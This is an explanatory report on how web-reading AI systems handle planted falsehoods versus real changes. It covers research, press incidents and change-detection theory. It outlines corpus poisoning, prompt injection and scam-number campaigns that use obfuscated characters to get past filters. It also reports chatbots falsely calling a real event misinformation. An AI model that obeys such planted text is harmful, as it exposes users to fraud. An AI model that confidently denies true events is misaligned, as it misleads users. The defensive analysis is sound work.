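# Resisting planted falsehoods and accepting real changes in AI systems that read the live web

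## How does an AI system answer from live web pages, and in what two ways can it be wrong?

A large language model learns facts only during training. If a company changes its chief executive a month later, the model on its own will keep giving the old name. Developers get round this by connecting the model to a search engine. The system fetches relevant documents, and the model writes its answer from them. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Early RAG systems searched a fixed collection of documents, while a live-web system searches the current web, so the same question can return different pages each time. *RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a proposed defence for live-web systems, lists ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok as well-known examples of them.

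Anyone can publish on the web, and most old pages stay up. An AI system that reads the live web therefore has to reject false claims that someone planted for it to find, while accepting true reports that a fact has changed. These requirements conflict because both the planted claim and the true report contradict the system's earlier answer.

### From question to answer

Suppose a user asks on 1 May who the chief executive of company X is, and the right answer is Adams. The system turns the question into a search query. The search engine returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, a link and a snippet of text, and the system keeps the top k. Chen and colleagues use k = 10 and k = 50 in their experiments. The model reads some or all of these results and writes an answer, usually with a citation.

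A retriever R takes the question q and returns a set of documents D = {d₁, …, dₖ}, and a generator G, the language model, produces the answer a = G(q, D). On the live web the documents depend on the date, so at time t the system fetches D(t) and answers a(t) = G(q, D(t)). The same question can therefore get different answers at different times. Many newer systems run this process as a loop, which *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes as agentic search. The model reads the results, issues another query, and stops when it judges the evidence sufficient or runs out of budget.

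An AI system that "reads" the live web may not open any of the pages it finds. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked a deployed model on 8 August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model ran one search, got 18 results and opened none of them. It then confirmed the claim and cited an outdated article on PayPal's own website, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

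The model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, answered from snippets alone in 53.6% of its search episodes. When Walters and colleagues gave Luna and six configurations of openly available models identical search results, the snippet-only answers were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% of answers where the model opened a page and cited it. That gap might only reflect the kinds of question on which models skip the pages, but a further test suggests that access to the page matters for at least some models. In that test, gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the right page among the results, and none when the experimenters put the same page in its prompt.

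Suppose the user asks about company X again on 1 June. This time eight of the top ten pages name Adams and two name Brown, and the system has to give one name. The board may have replaced Adams last week, and most pages have not been updated. Or Adams may still hold the job, and someone has published two false pages.

### What the answer can rest on

The system's stored knowledge is what the model learned in training and can state without reading anything. It goes out of date as facts change. Walters and colleagues collected facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff that any of their models reported, and asked Luna about 103 of them with search switched off. Luna got 23.3% right, presumably by inference. Stored knowledge can also be false from the start if the training text contained errors.

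Searching the live web helps AI systems answer questions about facts that change. On a set of hard questions about fast-changing facts, Hu and colleagues measured GPT-5.4 at 48.6% accuracy without search and 70.1% with it. But a page can mislead in several ways, which they illustrate with the record for Album of the Year wins at the Grammys. A page from before February 2024 reports a tie between two audio engineers at four wins each, which was true then. A newer page gives Taylor Swift as the record holder, which is true only if the question is limited to artists. An unreliable site republishes the old tie under a 2026 date. Another unreliable page gives a made-up holder with six wins. All four would produce a wrong answer, though only the last contains a made-up fact.

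Some systems also keep their own earlier answers. RADAR, for example, carries last month's conclusion into this month's search. An earlier answer is useful evidence when a fact rarely changes, but it can go out of date, and it can be false if last month's pages were false. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that keep records between tasks, describes both failures. A summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because the system retrieves it more readily. A poisoned record can sit unused and then cause harm long after the attacker has left, and checking the current pages at that point will not remove it.

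These sources of information often conflict. *Task Matters* (2025) repeats a standard classification of such conflicts: the retrieved text may contradict the model's stored knowledge, the retrieved passages may contradict one another, or the stored knowledge may contradict itself. The question about company X on 1 June involves a conflict between pages, and probably one with stored knowledge too.

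How models handle such a conflict depends on which passages they are given. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, had a language model write coherent passages that contradicted the tested models' stored answers. Earlier experimenters had concluded that models stick to their stored answers, but they had only swapped one name for another in an existing text, which left sentences that made little sense. Given a coherent false passage as the only evidence, models mostly followed it. Given that passage together with one that supported their stored answer, they tended to keep the stored answer. The same model can therefore accept or reject a claim depending on what else the search returned. *Task Matters* also lists a majority bias, a tendency to choose the answer that more of the documents support, which on 1 June would favour Adams whether or not that was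 correct.

A web page can affect a model's internal processing but not enough to change its outdated answer. Walters and colleagues gave models a prompt that named a footballer's former club as his current one and included his up-to-date Wikipedia page, then measured how strongly each club ranked at successive layers of the network. When one small model, qwen3-8b, answered wrongly, the new club ranked ahead in the early part of the upper layers, but the old one overtook it in the last few. This evidence is a correlation across layers in a few models, and the experimenters did not intervene to test the cause.

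### The two errors

If the system's answer on 1 May was right, there are four possibilities on 1 June.

| | The system keeps "Adams" | The system switches to "Brown" |
|---|---|---|
| **Adams is still chief executive** | Correct: it has resisted a false report | Wrong: it has accepted an adversarial update |
| **Brown has replaced Adams** | Wrong: it has missed a genuine change | Correct: it has updated |

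An adversarial update is a false claim that somebody puts on the web to make the system replace a correct answer with the false one. A genuine change is a real event that makes the previously correct answer wrong. The table leaves out some outcomes, such as declining to answer or switching to a third name, and simplifies what attackers might want. For example, an attacker could also republish old pages under new dates so that the system keeps answering "Adams" after Adams has left.

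*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured two similar errors. Context bias is the probability that a model answers wrongly when the page is wrong and the model's unaided answer was right. Prior bias is the probability that it answers wrongly when the page is right and its unaided answer was wrong. Across 1,294 questions, on subjects from drug doses to Olympic records, GPT-4o adopted the page's false value in 60.8% of the cases where its unaided answer was right. It kept its own wrong answer in only 4.1% of the cases where the page was right. GPT-4o is now an old model and each question came with a single page, so the figures are weak evidence about current products, but they show that a system can make one error far more often than the other.

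### Two kinds of attack

Corpus poisoning means planting pages that contain false but plausible claims. The model uses these pages as it would any others, so when it reads that Brown runs company X, it reports that. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that the model will read, so that it ignores the user's question and produces what the attacker wants. The injected text does not need to make a plausible claim about company X, because the attack works by getting the model to follow the instructions.

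Neither attack requires access to the system itself. In Chen and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can only put text where a search is likely to find it, and cannot alter the model, the search engine or the user's question. The defender does not know whether an attack is under way or how many of the retrieved pages are bad, and in a live-web system that number can differ from one search to the next.

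Poisoning makes it harder to accept real changes than hidden commands do, because a well-made poisoned page has the same form as a true announcement. A filter can look for hidden commands, which a truthful news report has no reason to contain.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Papers on these attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. They also report benign accuracy, the share of questions the system answers correctly when nobody is attacking. They should also report the update delay, the time between a genuine change and the system's first correct answer about it.

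A low attack success rate can be nearly useless by itself, because a system can avoid the attacker's answer and still be wrong. Chen and colleagues tested AstuteRAG, a defence that combines retrieved pages with the model's stored knowledge, on questions about the news. When the top-ranked of ten pages contained an injected instruction, an undefended system gave the attacker's answer 74% of the time and AstuteRAG gave it 1% of the time, but each answered only 25% of the questions correctly. With no attack, AstuteRAG answered 35% correctly and the undefended system answered 75% correctly.

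Benign accuracy can also make a system look better than it is, because most facts do not change in a given month. Suppose a system is asked every day for a year to name the chief executives of 100 companies, and ten of the companies replace theirs at mid-year. If the system never changes its answers, it is wrong about ten companies for half the year, which is 5% of all its answers. Its scores of 95% on benign accuracy and 0% on attack success would look excellent. But anyone who asks about one of those ten companies after June gets the wrong name, and the system's update delay is infinite.

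The opposite extreme is a system that always repeats the newest page. It picks up all ten changes as soon as they are published, but it also repeats any false name that appears on the newest page. If attackers invent new chief executives for ten other companies at mid-year and keep their pages the newest, this system also ends the year at 95% accuracy. Its errors affect different people, because they come from accepting false claims rather than missing real changes.

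A model at either extreme can pass a badly built test. Wu and colleagues point out that a model can do very well on a test of rejecting false pages by ignoring every page. Hu and colleagues found the reverse problem in two existing benchmarks of changing facts. Nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct one, so a model could do well by picking the newest.

Training a model only to resist persuasion, or only to accept it, has a similar effect. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, studied arguments in conversation rather than web pages, but the pattern carries over. An adversary could talk Llama-3.1-70B into a false answer 60.8% of the time. Training it only to resist persuasion cut that to 15.1%, and training it only to accept persuasion raised it to 85.8%. However, the model trained only to resist did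 poorly on a test where half the dialogues offered a correction it should have accepted. With training on an even mix of both, the adversary succeeded 22.7% of the time, and results on the balanced test were the best, with accuracy averaged over three models rising from 48.9% before training to 63.9%.

### Where "stability-plasticity" comes from

Chen and colleagues call the tension between resisting attacks and accepting changes a "stability-plasticity" dilemma. Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, traces the phrase to his 1980 work on how a brain can learn quickly without losing what it already knows.

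Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, write that an artificial network must be plastic enough to learn about significant new events and stable enough to withstand irrelevant or often repeated ones. Their design has one subsystem that handles familiar inputs and another that interrupts it when something unfamiliar arrives. Without the second, they argue, the network either is too rigid to form new categories or endlessly rewrites the ones it has.

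Researchers in this field worried about forgetting. In *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013) credit McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) with describing catastrophic forgetting, in which a network exposed to new information completely loses what it had learned. They place entrenchment at the opposite extreme, where early learning becomes so fixed that later items have little effect.

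A live-web system faces a different version of the problem. The classical network should learn new information while keeping the old, but when company X appoints a new chief executive, a live-web system should replace the old name with the new one. Ding and colleagues note that the tension reappears in systems that store information in outside records rather than in the network's weights. "Stability-adaptability trade-off" is a better name here for the tension between keeping an answer despite false reports and changing it promptly in response to true ones.

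The larger difference is that a live-web system can face an attacker. Carpenter and Grossberg wanted to protect their network from a flood of irrelevant experience, which is not designed to mislead. An attacker chooses which question to target and when, and can copy the form of a real announcement. The network learns when its input is unfamiliar, and an attacker can manufacture unfamiliar input. The network also becomes more careful after a mistake brings negative feedback, but a live-web system that names the wrong chief executive may get no such feedback, since the user who asked presumably did not know the answer either.

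## How have deployed chatbots failed in each direction?

Commercial chatbots have told users that a real event never happened, and they have repeated claims that somebody made up and posted the day before. Most of the evidence comes from journalists and security firms, who asked the chatbots questions and published the answers.

### The capture that two chatbots denied

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. A little before 9 am Eastern time that day, after news organisations had reported the capture, the magazine WIRED asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity why the US had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. According to the passages quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and added that Maduro was still in power. It attributed the user's confusion to sensational headlines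 and social media misinformation. Perplexity, an AI search service that advertises "real-time answers", replied that no credible reporting supported the premise and that claims of a capture probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Claude and Gemini did not make the mistake, according to the AI critic Gary Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

WIRED called such answers "expected behavior", because the version of ChatGPT it used had no training data from after September 2024. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, disagreed in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). It asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the training data was presumably just as old.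 The Tow Center concluded that the fault lay in how ChatGPT decides when to search.

Chatbots do not search for every question, because searching uses computing resources and slows the answer down. An automated router decides when to search based on the question and its context, and the companies do not disclose how it decides. In the notation introduced earlier, the answer is a(t) = G(q, D(t)) only if the router sends the question to the search engine. Otherwise the answer is G(q, ∅), where ∅ means no documents, and nothing anyone publishes can affect it. The update delay then depends on the router, even if the news spreads quickly and the model would have weighed the pages well.

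The router has to decide whether the model's stored knowledge is out of date before the system has retrieved anything newer. If a user asks about an invasion that is missing from that knowledge, there may have been one, or the user may be confused. A router that relies on the stored knowledge will tend to misjudge the most surprising events.

ChatGPT therefore missed a real change, but its answer doesn't show a system resisting planted pages because, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, it hadn't retrieved any pages. Its remarks about misinformation probably arose because the question conflicted with its training data, though they sound like the result of checking sources. The Tow Center worries that confident denials like these persuade users that somebody has manipulated them. It also notes that OpenAI and Perplexity both advertise web search as a way to keep answers current, and it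 calls the failure to use it on a plain question about the news "a product defect".

Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". Columbia Journalism Review takes this to mean that something about the wording or context led the system to use less computing power on the question, so the answer could have been based on old data.

Among products, this is the clearest example of a guard against deception blocking a true update. The system marked a question as suspicious, gave it less effort, and apparently missed the current reports as a result. Without them, the true premise looked false, and the system told the user it was probably misinformation. Putting little effort into fraudulent questions is sensible, but a question about a real event can seem strange enough to get the same treatment.

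The example depends on one brief statement from a spokesperson, and "fraud" is ambiguous. Perplexity may have meant that the question looked like a hoax, or like automated traffic or some other abuse of the service. In the second case, the filter never checked the claim about Venezuela, though it still kept a true report out of the answer.

The errors did not last long for people who asked directly. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after WIRED and found that it no longer made the mistake. Readers commenting on Slashdot that afternoon reported up-to-date answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. On 5 January Republic World (2026) questioned ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok about the capture, and most answered accurately.

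Marcus and the Tow Center explain the recovery differently. Marcus thinks OpenAI patched the problem by hand, as he believes AI companies constantly do, and that the underlying model is still out of date. The Tow Center thinks the router is inconsistent. If Marcus is right, the chatbot should keep answering the patched question correctly, but if the Tow Center is right, it should still fail occasionally.

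One later anecdote fits the Tow Center's account slightly better. Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* describes a blogger mentioning Maduro's capture in passing during a longer conversation with a chatbot about foreign policy. The chatbot insisted that Maduro was in Caracas and still president. A passing remark is probably less likely than a direct question to make a router start a search. But this is one user's story, and a patch that covered only direct questions would produce the same error.

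### An invented championship

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", on his own website. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. He said in an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that the article took him 20 minutes to write, and that Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated the claim but Claude did not.

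Germain also invented traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. His interviewer searched for them during the recording, and Google's AI Overview described a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland who directed traffic with hoops.

These were easy targets. Google's search data for the hot-dog topic is a flat line, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, so hardly anyone had ever looked for an answer. Germain's test shows that one page can be enough to mislead a chatbot when no other page addresses the question. It is poor evidence of how hard it would be to overturn a correct answer that many pages support, such as the name of company X's chief executive.

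Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take the title from Germain with her own article, which he remembers as describing a later contest in Paris. The chatbot she tested still named Germain. He told Scientific American that this was probably because of the number of pages that repeated his claim. These included his original article, several blog posts and his BBC report, even though the BBC report said the claim was false.

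Notopoulos's page looked like a genuine change because it reported a newer contest with a new winner. The chatbot was right to reject it, but if Germain's explanation is correct, it did so because more pages named him. It would presumably have rejected a true report from Paris for the same reason. The false claim had become the established answer within weeks, which gave it the advantage over newer claims that true answers usually have.

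Press coverage corrected at least one system. On 25 February, an anonymous commenter on Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) asked Grok about the championship. Grok still named Germain as the "self-proclaimed" champion, but explained that he had made up the contest to test AI systems. Google and OpenAI told Germain that they already knew about this kind of manipulation and were working on it.

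Some people do this for money. Germain found AI health answers that drew on a fake study posted by the maker of a medical product, and personal finance answers that drew on sponsored content. Governments try it too. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website for a fake American think tank that published more than half a million words in nine days. An advertising firm built the site, and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The volume shows how hard the firm tried to influence chatbots, but not whether it succeeded.

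Chatbots resisted state propaganda fairly well when NPR tested them. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had pushed between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR judged that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". One plausible reason is that reporters and fact-checkers also cover the subjects of these stories, so a search can find pages that contradict them, whereas nobody had written anything to contradict Germain.

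### Phone numbers that seem to have changed

A false customer-service number is harder to detect than an invented championship because companies really do change their numbers, often without announcing it. The first sign of a real change may be a few pages that list a different number from the older ones.

In September 2026 three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, described a large operation of this kind under the name Dark Sourcery. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that they detected active attacks on 374 well-known brands, mainly airlines, travel platforms and banks. Someone who asks a chatbot how to cancel a flight gets the number of a professional-sounding call centre, where staff offer to help with the cancellation but charge far more than the official rate.

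The scammers post thousands of new entries a day on social media and on government and university websites. They write the phone numbers with emojis and unusual Unicode characters, which get past filters, but the AI systems still read them as numbers. After a site removes a post, chatbots can still draw on copies in web archives. Lasker says that a number seems trustworthy to users partly because several sources corroborate it, and in these cases the scammers wrote the sources. The basic method was not new, as Gizmodo had already covered a report by the security company Aurascape on scam numbers in Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews.

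Google and OpenAI both rejected the researchers' reports. Google said that misleading AI answers were "out of scope" for its vulnerability reward programme. OpenAI closed its case as "not reproducible" because a model's responses vary from one query to the next.

The answers do vary, as OpenAI says, but a scam phone number that appears in one answer out of twenty still reaches many callers. The variation also weakens any claim that a company has fixed a problem, because the next answer after a good one might be bad. Most of the retests after the Maduro incident amount to a few good answers, so they are weak evidence of a fix.

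### Shops that have closed, moved or never existed

In June 2026, scammers exploited the fact that Russell & Bromley, a British shoe retailer, had stopped trading as an independent business. They built convincing copies of its website and got them into ChatGPT's shopping results, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores*. A chatbot that knew the independent shop had gone would have had reason to distrust any site claiming to be it, so the scam worked best on a system that both missed the real change and accepted the fake shop. Freiberger reported in *ChatGPT Shopping Results Are Being Hijacked by Scammers* that, according to a ChatGPT representative, the fraudulent shops were no longer in its search index. Removing the sites that someone has found doesn't stop scammers from building others.

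*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a larger test, carried out in September 2026 by Podqi, a company that sells brands protection against counterfeits. Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, such as where to buy their products and what their regional websites were. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that contained a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it.

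Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that about 9% of 6,795 chatbot answers contained a risky site. Of those, 57% recommended the site, so roughly one answer in twenty recommended a risky shop. For questions about regional sites and international delivery, 16% of answers contained a risky site. In one case Perplexity named an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. Risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones, as one would expect if scams succeed most easily where they compete with few genuine pages.

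These percentages are not attack success rates, because Podqi counted an answer as risky even if it mentioned a site to warn against it, and the chatbots had invented some of the regional shops. Podqi also counted abandoned web addresses. When a brand leaves an address and a chatbot keeps giving out the old one, the chatbot has missed a real change. If a scammer later buys that address, the same answer leads to a fake shop, even though the chatbot has not accepted any new claim.

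Podqi wrote the questions itself, so its figures do not show how often real shoppers see such sites. It also sells brand protection, so it has an interest in the problem looking large. The risky share fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second, but two rounds in one month are too few to tell whether the companies fixed something or the search results varied as they ordinarily do. Google and OpenAI said they were still improving accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its good results in independent tests and conceded that no system is perfectly accurate.

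### Would fixing one error cause the other?

ChatGPT denied a true report in January and repeated a false one in February. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI made ChatGPT search more readily after the Maduro incident and so exposed it to Germain's page. The January failure probably arose in the router, before any search, and the February failure arose in how the system treated what it found, so a system can have both weaknesses at once.

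Comparing products does not reveal a trade-off either.

| | Maduro's capture (January) | Hot-dog title (February) | Answers with risky shops (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT** | Denied it | Repeated it | 8% |
| **Perplexity** | Denied it | No result reported | 15% |
| **Gemini** | Did not deny it | Repeated it | 4% |
| **Claude** | Did not deny it | Did not repeat it | Not tested |

Perplexity denied the capture and also had the highest share of risky shops, while Claude avoided the error in both tests that included it. If the products differed only in how readily they accept new claims, those that denied the capture should have been the best at avoiding false shops. But the first two columns each rest on a single incident, and the companies may have changed their products between January and September. One system can also make fewer errors of both kinds than another and still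 face a trade-off between them, which would show up only when its developers adjusted it.

Such an adjustment could trade one error for the other. Suppose a chatbot searches for half of all questions and accepts a planted claim in 10% of the searches that return one. An attacker who targets questions at random then succeeds 5% of the time. If the developers make the chatbot search every time, it no longer misses changes because it didn't search, but the attacker's success rate doubles to 10%. These numbers are invented, and the companies do not publish the real ones. To find them, someone would have to test the same version of a product on both real changes and planted claims, before and after its developers changed how often it searches.

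## Why does the first report of a real change look like an attack?

A chatbot that searches for every question and opens every result still has to decide which pages to believe. Sometimes no rule can work, because the chatbot can find exactly the same pages after a real change as after an attack.

### Two histories, one set of pages

In the company X example, eight pages name Adams and two name Brown on 1 June. The two pages about Brown may be early reports of a real appointment, or an attacker may have written them. If the attacker imitates a real announcement well enough, the system gets the same ten pages in both cases. A rule that uses only the pages' content must then give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

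Choosing at random doesn't help. If the rule answers "Brown" with probability p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p when the appointment is real and with probability p when it is fake. The two error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

The argument works for any number of sources. Suppose a designer wants a system that M lying sources can never fool. When M honest sources are the first to report a real change, M liars could have made the same reports, so the system cannot accept the change until at least one more source reports it.

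Protection against liars therefore makes a system slower to accept a real change. Suppose honest pages about Brown appear 1, 2, 5, 12 and 30 days after the appointment (the dates are invented). A system with no protection against liars can switch to Brown on day 1. A system that two liars can never fool has to wait until day 5, and one that four liars can never fool has to wait until day 30.

The limit applies only to systems that rely on what the sources say, so a system that can check claims another way could avoid it. It also assumes that the attacker imitates a real change perfectly, and many attackers are careless. Even then, the two histories need not be equally likely, so a system that knows how often companies change their chief executives can still guess better than chance.

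Ren, Yan and Mo (2017) prove a formal version of the limit for sensor networks in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Byzantine Sensors*. In engineering, a "Byzantine" component is one that can misbehave in any way, including by sending false data in coordination with others. In the paper's model, m sensors send readings to a centre that must decide which of two states the world is in. An attacker controls n of the sensors and knows both the true state and the centre's decision rule.

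An attacker who can control any five of ten sensors can hide whether an event has happened. If it hasn't, the attacker makes sensors 1 to 5 behave as though it had. If it has, the attacker makes sensors 6 to 10 behave as though it hadn't. Either way, sensors 1 to 5 indicate an event and sensors 6 to 10 indicate none, so the centre can't tell the two cases apart, however many readings it collects. When n of m sensors are compromised and n is less than half of m, the probability of error after k rounds of readings can fall no faster than roughly e^(−(m−2n)Ck), where C measures how clearly one uncompromised sensor's readings distinguish the two states. Each compromised sensor cancels one uncompromised sensor, so when n reaches half of m, the exponent is zero and more readings don't reduce the error.

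Half of the sources is far more than the two pages in ten that confuse the system on 1 June. The thresholds differ because Ren and colleagues' honest sensors all respond to the true state, while most honest web pages still describe the old state for a while after a change. Until a third honest site reports Brown's appointment, two dishonest sites can imitate all the honest reports of it.

### Noticing a change when every source is honest

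The natural response is to wait for more evidence. Since the 1950s, statisticians have studied how long to wait, a problem they call quickest change detection. An observer watches a stream of noisy observations whose statistical behaviour may change at an unknown moment, and has to raise an alarm soon after it does.

Two numbers describe how well a rule does this. The average time to a false alarm is how long the rule runs, on average, before it raises an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the time from a real change to the alarm, the equivalent of a live-web system's update delay. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows the tradeoff between them in a simulated run where the average of some noisy data rises from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500. With an alarm threshold of 2, the rule detects the change 60 observations late. With a threshold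 of 1, it would react faster, but it raises a false alarm at observation 112.

That rule is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which Page introduced in 1954, according to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the field. CUSUM keeps a running score that rises with each observation that is more likely after a change than before it, and falls with each one that is less likely. The score never drops below zero, so a long period without a change does not delay the alarm when one occurs. The rule raises the alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

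In symbols, let f₀(x) be the probability of observing x before the change and f₁(x) the probability after it. The evidence in one observation is ℓ(x) = log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), using natural logarithms. The score starts at W₀ = 0 and follows

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(Xₙ)),

and the alarm comes at the first n for which Wₙ ≥ b, where b is the threshold.

Suppose the chief executive of company X is either Adams or Brown, and the system reads one new article about the company each day. Of these articles, 80% name the right person and 20% name the other. An article that names Brown adds log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 to the score, and an article that names Adams subtracts 1.39. If the first five articles name Brown, Brown, Adams, Brown and Brown, the daily scores are 1.39, 2.77, 1.39, 2.77 and 4.16. With a threshold of 4, the system switches to Brown on the fifth day.

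A much lower rate of false alarms costs surprisingly little extra delay. While nothing has changed, the score tends to fall, and the chance that it happens to be above b at any given moment is at most e^(−b). The time to a false alarm therefore grows exponentially with the threshold. After a real change the score climbs at a steady average rate, so the delay grows only in proportion to the threshold. Write γ for the required average time to a false alarm and D for the average evidence per observation after the change. A threshold of b = log γ is high enough, and the delay is then about

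log γ / D.

In the example with articles, D is about 0.83 per day. A threshold of 4 allows a false alarm no more than once in about 55 days on average, with a delay of about five days. Raising the threshold to 8.2 reduces false alarms to no more than one in ten years on average, but increases the delay to about ten days. *Change, dependence, and discovery* credits Lorden with proving in 1971 that CUSUM's delay grows with the logarithm of γ, the average time between false alarms. Xie and colleagues report later proofs that, for large γ, no other rule can achieve a delay shorter than log γ / D.

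If live-web systems worked under these conditions, the trade-off between stability and adaptability would hardly matter, because a designer could make false updates extremely rare by accepting a few days' delay. But the result assumes that D stays fixed. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) considers an adversary who causes the change, knows γ, and makes the altered data increasingly resemble normal data as γ grows. D then shrinks as log γ rises, and the delay can grow much faster than log γ. The result also assumes that the sources are honest.

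### What one liar does

Bayraktar and Lai worked out what happens when one source lies. In *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2013), they consider N sources that each send a continuous noisy signal. The signal averages 0 before the change and μ after it, and all the honest sources respond to the change at the same moment. The centre adds up the evidence from all of them and applies CUSUM with threshold ν. If everyone is honest, then

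average time to a false alarm = 2(e^ν − ν − 1) / (Nμ²),

detection delay = 2(e^(−ν) + ν − 1) / (Nμ²).

With ten sources, a signal strength of μ = 1 and a threshold of ν = 10, e^ν is about 22,026. False alarms are rare, with an average time to a false alarm of 2 × 22,015 / 10, or about 4,403 units of time. The centre detects a real change quickly, after a delay of 2 × 9 / 10, or 1.8 units.

Suppose nothing has changed, but one of the ten sources lies by sending a signal of strength 10, as much as all ten honest sources combined would send after a real change. The other nine send only noise. The centre monitors the total, which is statistically identical to what it would be after a real change. The average time to a false alarm therefore falls from 4,403 units to 1.8, the same as the average time to detect a real change.

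A higher threshold can't fix this. To restore the average time to a false alarm to 4,403 while the liar is active, the centre would need a threshold of about 22,000. But the liar's total looks just like a real change, so after a real change ten honest sources would also take 4,403 units to reach that threshold. Detection is faster if the liar keeps pushing the total upwards after the change, but the delay is still at least 1,570 units by Bayraktar and Lai's formula. The delay now grows in proportion to the time between false alarms instead of its logarithm, so if the centre makes false alarms ten times rarer, it takes ten times as long to detect each real change.

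The remedy is to give each source its own CUSUM score instead of combining them, and to have the centre act only when a second source raises an alarm. A single dishonest source can cause only one alarm, however extreme its reports, so the other must come from an honest source. This second-alarm rule restores the logarithmic growth in detection delay.

To compare this rule with the original, we set each source's threshold, h, so that the average time to a false alarm is again about 4,400 units, even if the liar has already raised its alarm. Setting Bayraktar and Lai's lower bound on that time, about 2e^h / ((N − 1)μ²), equal to 4,400 gives h ≈ 9.89. Their bound on the delay, 4(e^(−h) + h − 1) / μ², is then about 36 units.

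| Rule, with ten sources | Who lies | Average time to a false alarm | Delay after a real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on the total, threshold 10 | Nobody | 4,403 | 1.8 |
| CUSUM on the total, threshold 10 | One source, reporting a false change | 1.8 | The rule is already useless |
| CUSUM on the total, threshold about 22,000 | One source, reporting a false change | 4,403 | At least about 1,570 |
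| Second alarm, threshold about 9.9 each | One source, in any way | About 4,400 or more | At most about 36 |

The figure of 36 is an upper bound, and the real delay is probably shorter. It is calculated for the worst thing the liar could do, and as if only two of the honest sources among the ten could raise an alarm. It is also slightly approximate, because the derivation uses only the largest term in the false-alarm formula. In simulations with nine sources, Bayraktar and Lai found delays shorter than their upper bounds.

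Most of the delay comes from not knowing which source is sending false reports. If the centre could identify that source, it could run ordinary CUSUM on the other nine and detect a change in about 2 units, with the same protection from false alarms. Without that information, detection can be up to 18 times slower.

Pooling some of the evidence recovers part of that loss. Bayraktar and Lai also divide the sources into three groups, run CUSUM on the total within each group, and wait for two groups to raise an alarm. The liar can distort only its own group's total. For nine sources and the same time between false alarms, their formulas give a delay of at most about 11 units with groups and 35 without.

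### Several liars

If up to M sources may lie, the natural rule is to wait for M + 1 alarms, so that at least one comes from an honest source. Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai (2016) analyse this rule in *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection*. They also allow for a complication that matters on the web, which is that some honest sources never notice the change and keep reporting the old state.

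The M liars can best cause a false alarm by all raising alarms immediately. The centre then acts as soon as one honest source raises an alarm by mistake. They can best delay a true alarm by all staying silent, which forces the centre to wait for alarms from M + 1 honest sources. The rule therefore works only if more than M honest sources notice the change. If only M notice it, the last alarm has to come from an honest source that raises it by mistake, so the delay is as long as the wait for a false alarm.

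This is the same condition as in the argument about the ten pages, which showed that no rule can safely accept a change that only M sources report. Fellouris and colleagues show what happens above that limit. When more than M honest sources have noticed the change, the delay again grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms.

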